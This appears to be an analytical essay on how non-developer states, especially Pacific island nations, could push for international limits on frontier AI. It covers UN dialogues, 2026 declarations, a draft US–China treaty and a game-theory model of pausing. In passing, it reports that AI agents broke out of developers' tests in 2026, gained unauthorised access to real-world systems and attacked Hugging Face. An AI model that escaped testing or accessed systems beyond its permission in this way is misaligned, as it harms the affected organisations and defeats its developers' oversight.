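The UN handles civilian AI separately from military AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the discussions that created its scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the General Assembly approved without a vote in August 2025. Governments scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Every country has a seat, but participants meet to share experience and discuss cooperation, with no mandate to negotiate limits. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* says both bodies are meant to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides. Governments that want to close a digital divide are concerned about getting too little AI, which is almost the opposite of being endangered by somebody else's.

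Danger became the main subject in 2026, after AI agents broke out of their developers' tests. On 21 September Norway and Finland led a group of governments in issuing the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
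- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The Call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Australia, Canada and Germany, but no Pacific island states. The organisers left it open for other leaders to endorse.

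The Call contains no binding limits on AI. Its signatories asked companies for mandatory testing, which companies cannot impose on their competitors. They asked UN members only to "explore" a new institution. But an institution that could verify safety measures and convene governments when agreed thresholds were reached would go considerably further than the UN's dialogue, and it would give states without developers a recognised role in the decisions.

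The signatories also named no company or country when they mentioned AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia had a specific grievance, since OpenAI had told his government about the Medicare breach only 11 days earlier, but the text he signed treats the danger as a shared problem for industry, governments and society. This wording made it easier for 20 countries to sign, but it held no developer or home government accountable.

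President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). A day after his speech, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The American companies were asking for more international coordination than their president would accept. Other governments can cite this support in Washington, but a company may favour common standards mainly to replace stricter national laws.

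Some of the same governments went further in Paris on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hugging Face also signed, a few months after OpenAI's agents attacked it. The American and Chinese governments did not take part, and Google and Meta did not sign.

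The Paris text is more specific than the Call. Developers committed to building ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations. None of these commitments has the force of a treaty, and the text sets no penalty for a company that breaks them.

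One sentence comes close to the islands' complaint. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, both to protect those affected, "including where harm crosses borders", and to give AI companies legal certainty. A country harmed by a foreign model could still cite the first purpose, in words that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. But the governments did not say who should pay or which court should decide.

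Such promises are easy to make until a binding text is proposed. Britain and Japan signed in Paris one week before the Geneva conference, where diplomats counted both among the countries resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. Türkiye also resisted them, although it had signed the September Call, which says that AI must remain under human control. These governments can fairly reply that weapons and civilian models are different subjects, but a state that will not accept binding rules on its own weapons may be no more willing to impose them on its companies.

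### The Pacific's first common position

In early September 2026, Pacific Islands Forum leaders agreed on their first collective position on AI at the meeting in Palau where they also adopted the Belau Declaration on climate change. They endorsed the Pacific Digital and Artificial Intelligence Technology Principles, according to PINA's *Pacific Leaders set AI rules, push stronger digital connectivity* (2026). The leaders want AI to be "human-centred, inclusive and aligned with Pacific values", and to narrow existing inequalities. They called for protection of Pacific languages, cultures and traditional knowledge, more local skills, and digital sovereignty, meaning greater control over their own data and systems. They also asked for transparency, accountability, safety and meaningful human oversight, and raised the energy use and environmental impact of digital infrastructure.

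The same leaders who told the rest of the world to keep the 1.5°C warming limit within reach have mainly set out how AI should develop in their own region. Their principles, as PINA reports them, include no request to the United States or China, no mention of catastrophic risk and no proposal to limit frontier models. Human oversight of a welfare system in Suva is a sensible aim, but it would not prevent a company in San Francisco from losing control of a model.

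The worry about culture has something in common with the older complaints. A model trained mostly on English text by foreign companies may handle Pacific languages badly, or use traditional knowledge without the consent of the people it belongs to. Islanders would bear that loss while the companies kept most of the profit. This grievance is more distinctive than extinction and does not depend on forecasts of catastrophe. But it supports rules on data and consent much better than it supports a ban on building certain systems.

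The position is still provisional. Foreign ministers backed the principles in August and want governments to test and adapt them so that leaders can consider a Pacific AI governance framework in 2027. According to PINA's *Pacific Ministers back AI rules and safer digital spaces as connectivity expands* (2026), the ministers also linked technology to the region's Ocean of Peace Declaration and stressed that it should be used peacefully. The framework's drafters could use that link to address foreign developers or military AI. Australia and New Zealand are also Forum members, and Australia has already signed the Call.

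### Why the islands have not led

Lack of staff is part of the explanation. Every UN member has a mission in New York, but some have none in Geneva, where the talks on autonomous weapons take place. According to Bhila, who interviewed diplomats there, a government can vote for another state's resolution with little effort, but in consensus talks it has to understand the technical points and defend its interests for years. Sixty-three states in the Global South have not joined the weapons convention. Bhila uses "small" to mean weak compared with the major powers, so some of the countries in the study are far larger than Tuvalu, whose difficulties are presumably worse.

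Bigger governments are stretched as well. Bruun and colleagues report that 31 member states replied when the UN Secretary-General asked for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. They suggest that governments have less capacity to work on the wider subject, or less developed positions on it.

But the islands led on climate change despite their small missions. A small population does not rule out a role in AI diplomacy either. Iceland, which is far richer than Vanuatu but has only slightly more people, signed the Call. Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, signed in Paris.

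Pacific governments' priorities explain more. In the autumn of 2026, they were preparing a climate summit in Fiji and Tuvalu, negotiating at COP31 and taking a resolution on the Marshall Islands' nuclear legacy through the Human Rights Council. Moving a diplomat to AI would have meant taking one off a campaign in which the islands already have allies, evidence and diplomatic standing. They would start with less on AI, because they cannot show that the gravest danger threatens them more than anyone else. They also have more immediate digital concerns. Forum ministers want a regional approach to social media's effects on young people, and Forum leaders want better cybersecurity.

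Dependence on the United States may discourage some governments, though the evidence is mixed. On the day of the three AI votes, Fiji, Micronesia and Palau joined the United States and Israel in opposing a resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. But no Pacific island state voted against any of the AI resolutions. Micronesia and Palau also later helped draft the climate resolution that the United States tried to stop.

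The wish for access is probably at least as important. Undersea cables now reach every Forum member, and many islanders are only beginning to get internet connections good enough for routine AI use. Governments that need foreign companies to supply the technology and train their officials have little reason to begin by accusing them. They can reasonably want both access and protection, as the signatories of the Call did when they warned against widening the gap between countries. But a small delegation can press only a few demands at once, and Pacific leaders have so far put skills, connections and culture ahead of limits on frontier models.

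Campaign groups could supply the missing expertise, as foreign lawyers did for the Marshall Islands in The Hague. Bhila cites research warning that a state with few diplomats can lose control of its foreign policy to outsiders. A Pacific government that read out a speech on superintelligence written in California would invite suspicion that this had happened, and its voters might ask why it had given the subject priority over a sea wall.

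## Choosing a route to limits on AI: what leverage non-developer states have

If a non-developer state banned superintelligence on its own territory, hardly anything would change, because nobody was going to build it there. The companies that might build it are mostly in the United States and China, so a state that wants binding AI limits has to influence what those two governments allow.

### The case for leaving it to Washington and Beijing

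Many people who take the danger seriously think countries other than the United States and China are a distraction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these figures, other countries' restraint matters only once the United States and China have stopped.

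Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is blunter about the politics in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He sees no way Washington would let another country dictate what it does on AI, and he adds that the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, have drafted a treaty on this basis. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1,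 released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the 10²⁴ limit would allow.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to consent to any decision, and either could veto the technical staff's proposals. Other parties could attend a review conference every three years. They could also suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore these suggestions. An amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it.

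Scher and colleagues limit the number of deciding parties for two reasons. No agreement can work without these two powers, so it has to suit them. The rules would also need to change often as the technology develops, and two governments can approve a change faster than 190 can. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI.

The draft borrows much from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but is fairer in one respect, because its limits would bind the two leading powers from the start. Kiribati would still have no vote on how much danger its people should face.

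In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. At a November meeting in Shenzhen, their leaders agreed that humans should control major military decisions involving AI, though neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither country has accepted any limit on building more capable models.

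### When a pause serves both powers

Critics of a pause often argue that each power does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues tested this claim in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so their assumptions deserve scrutiny.

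The players are a leading state and a trailing one, and each can race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it scores 1 and the loser scores 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states score −C, where C is the harm from the catastrophe. Racing makes a state faster but gives it a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, a risk that pausing avoids.

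Suppose the two are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning eventually, and an expected score of 0.5. If one cheats, its chance of winning rises to about 82% when there is little uncertainty about the technology, and its expected score becomes:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is above 0.5 only while C is below about 1.6. Once both governments think that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, neither gains by breaking a pause that the other is keeping. The general condition is:

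C ≥ W × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × q ÷ (1 − s) − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and B measures the speed gained by racing. A pause is stable if the condition holds for both states. The formulas give these values for C:

| Situation | Neither breaks a mutual pause | Each pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
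| Evenly matched, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but the winner's advantage is 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first row, but with twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first row, but one side has an 80% chance of winning | 3.1 | 14.8 |

For a government, extinction would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. But for values between those in the two columns, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, because each side does what it expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that states can escape it by verifying each other's restraint. The last row of the table shows that a clear lead makes a pause harder to maintain, because a state that is far behind has more to gain by cheating.

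The model supports a delay better than a permanent ban, because even when both states pause, one of them eventually wins. It also treats each country as a single rational player, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election may make choices that harm the country in the long run.

Non-developer states are not players in this game and cannot win it, so each scores 1 − W if the winner keeps control and −C if the winner loses control. Such a state gains nothing from a faster race. If we ignore benefits that a pause would delay, such as new medicines, it therefore prefers a mutual pause even if the catastrophe would be fairly mild. To make a pause more likely, it would have to change something that matters to the players, for instance by helping them check on each other or by reducing what the winner could gain.

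Becoming a developer might undermine a state's efforts to limit AI. Reed reports that Leicht now wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of around $500 billion over four years. That could win them a place in the negotiations, but Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make restraint harder to sustain.

### Markets, chips, sites and votes

Countries without a frontier AI developer can refuse to buy AI systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers what 19 countries and territories and the European Union had put in writing by 30 July 2026. It defines AI middle powers as places that host no frontier developer but have some weight as markets or rule-makers. It counts 382 relevant provisions, of which only 85 were binding. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions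 and Brazil had 18, while ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

Most of these rules apply to people who use or distribute AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study requires a developer to evaluate its model. Eleven jurisdictions have created a body that can test models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results, for example by restricting a model's sale or ordering its withdrawal. Britain has more provisions than any country except Australia, but none of its 12 binding ones imposes a duty on model developers.

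Chips are a more direct form of leverage. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the most advanced chip factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML. Leicht accepts that suppliers have leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". He has a point about a complete embargo, which would ruin the supplier's own industry and invite retaliation. A milder condition would be more credible, such as requiring buyers to report where their chips are. Any later agreement would need that information anyway.

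Hosting data centres gives a country less leverage than it seems to. Countries with cheap electricity may end up hosting the machines "without capturing governance power", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026). Scher and colleagues mention an arrangement that would give hosts more say, in which the two powers would place important AI infrastructure in third countries. If either power left the agreement, the host could seize or destroy that power's equipment. The host would also risk being attacked. Katzke and Futerman think a state that feared a rival's superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres.

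In the General Assembly, other states can outvote the two powers to start negotiations, commission reports or request an advisory opinion, but they cannot make either country obey.

### A coalition, and who would control it

Pacific island states and middle powers have different things to offer.

| Contribution | Who could supply it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to a say over an imposed risk | Pacific island states | Most of the world can make the same claim |
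| Votes | Both | Resolutions do not bind developers |
| Experienced drafters | Vanuatu, which led two climate resolutions | Few staff and little AI expertise |
| A market | The EU, Brazil, Japan | The United States may retaliate |
| Evaluators | Britain, Japan, Canada | They test models only with the developers' agreement |
| Inputs | Taiwan, the Netherlands | Withholding them hurts the supplier |

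In a coalition, Vanuatu or Kiribati could present the demand and draft the text with a core group. British and Japanese evaluators could say which tests are feasible, and the EU and Brazil could make passing them a condition of sale. Support from poor and distant countries would make it harder to dismiss the conditions as European protectionism. In return, the island states could ask for prompt notice of incidents, help with cyber defence and access to the evaluators' findings.

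Larger members would be tempted to leave. Chatham House describes a scenario in which middle powers commit fully to one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access to its AI, without trying to pool their leverage. If the United States made that offer to two or three large economies, it could break up the coalition, and the islands would quickly lose most of the bargaining power the coalition gave them.

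Another worry is that outside groups, rather than the states fronting the campaign, would control it. Leicht accuses AI safety groups of treating middle powers as a means of changing American policy. He argues that they ask governments to use scarce influence on a global mission and then lose credibility when voters notice. His strongest example is a proposal by two such groups, Conjecture and ControlAI, that he says relies on threatening to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. The accusation would be more damaging in the Pacific, where a foreign group could easily have more AI specialists than the government it was advising. Pacific students began the climate campaign, but no comparable movement in the region is demanding limits on frontier AI.

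Leicht proposes starting from each country's own interests, such as protection against AI-assisted crime and a fair share of the economic gains. He wants funders to support local researchers without deciding their conclusions in advance. Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, suggests that Thailand's foreign ministry set up a working group of national and foreign experts so that its diplomats can propose specific rules. A Pacific government could set up a similar group through a regional body, and publish who pays its advisers and who wrote each draft. The government should be suspicious of advisers who would drop the project if it changed the text.

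Despite this criticism, AI limits may still be in an island's interests, since its people would die in a global catastrophe too. Leicht's preferred strategy also comes from outside the Pacific, so island governments should test it in the same way.

### A treaty without the developers

Supporters of AI limits could copy the landmine and nuclear bans by writing a treaty with whichever states are willing. A core group would host a conference on the dangers, win a General Assembly vote for negotiations, and draft a ban on training models above a set size. Canada launched the landmine talks in October 1996, and governments signed the treaty in December 1997. The nuclear ban took seven months from the Assembly's decision to an agreed text, and another three and a half years to come into force.

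AI would keep advancing while governments ratified a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about 47-fold over three and a half years. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then allow a model as capable as one that needed nearly 5 × 10²⁵ when diplomats agreed the text. The treaty would therefore need a technical body that could lower the limit without further ratification.

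A ban on assistance could make this treaty stronger than the nuclear one. Nuclear-armed states needed little from the countries that banned their weapons, whereas AI developers depend on foreign chips and chipmaking machines. If Taiwan and the Netherlands promised not to supply projects above the limit, it would affect American and Chinese companies immediately. Taiwan and the Netherlands would therefore face enormous pressure not to join.

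The most likely failure is a treaty whose members have nothing to give up. Kamnerdrat notes that the landmine campaign persuaded France to abandon its support for the slower, consensus-based talks, while the campaign against autonomous weapons, which began in 2013, has not won over any permanent member of the Security Council. He partly blames the lack of visible victims, and AI limits would have the same problem. Warning signs would be that no chip supplier or large market attends the first conference, or that negotiators drop the ban on assistance from the draft to attract more signatures.

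### Conditions on market entry

Conditions on market access could start sooner, because some of the law already exists. Governments could give their evaluators access to models before release and let a regulator stop a sale if a test goes badly. Ministries could require the same evidence from companies that want public contracts. This may take months and often needs no new statute. General laws take longer; Brazil's AI bill, for example, has been in committee for more than three years.

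Vanuatu's market of 324,000 people is too small to influence any developer. The country could require AI models to have passed the EU's checks. This rule would cost Vanuatu little to administer, but a company might stop serving the country.

It is uncertain whether European conditions change models elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe one view that a company can sell the same model everywhere and file more paperwork with European regulators. Another is that many of the EU's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more convincing for the most dangerous abilities, which a company would have to address in the model. But a condition on sales may not reach a model that a company keeps for its own use. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, so useful conditions would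 have to cover how a company trains and tests its models as well as what it sells.

Leicht expects developers to ask the American government to intervene when a rule becomes a real nuisance. The clearest warning that conditions on sale are failing would be a regulator that finds a serious fault and lets the sale go ahead, or keeps postponing its deadlines after threats from Washington. It would be a sign that the conditions are working if a company delayed a model worldwide because one large market had refused it.

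### An agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues imagine the two powers reaching their agreement in stages. They would start with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then give each other advance notice of large training runs, and later accept limits and inspections. The 2026 dialogue and incident channel fit the early stages. Other governments could ask both powers to extend the channel to any country affected by an incident, which might have spared Australia from waiting about three months to learn of a breach. These governments could also offer neutral inspectors to help with the trust problem described in the game theory.

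Arms control is usually slow. The 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic arsenals took nine years of intermittent negotiation. On the podcast High Variance, Leicht discussed why middle powers may have only a few years to act. A serious accident could frighten both leaders into moving faster, but nobody should count on it being harmless.

The talks could easily continue for years without producing a limit. If the two sides kept meeting but neither gave notice of a single training run, that would be a bad sign. The incident channel came out of a summit that also covered tariffs, coal and rare earths, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, so a trade quarrel could interrupt it. The two powers might also agree on strict controls for everyone else and loose ones for themselves. A draft that restricted other countries' chips before limiting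 American and Chinese training would be early evidence of that.

Only an agreement that includes the developer states could stop the most dangerous development, but other states can do little to start one. A non-developer state that wants limits on AI should therefore begin by setting conditions for access to its market, preferably in a coalition with a large market, because this would produce trained evaluators and evidence that an agreement could use later. A treaty without the developer states looks worth the effort only once a major chip supplier is willing to join.

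If the two powers do start drafting, other states should concentrate on who may relax the limits. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for letting two governments tighten a limit quickly, but it hardly justifies letting them loosen one quickly, since a delay in permitting a more dangerous model is much easier to correct than a mistaken decision to permit it. Non-developer states could ask that any loosening also require the consent of a majority of the other parties. They would have to secure this before signing, because under the present draft the Council could ignore the request afterwards.
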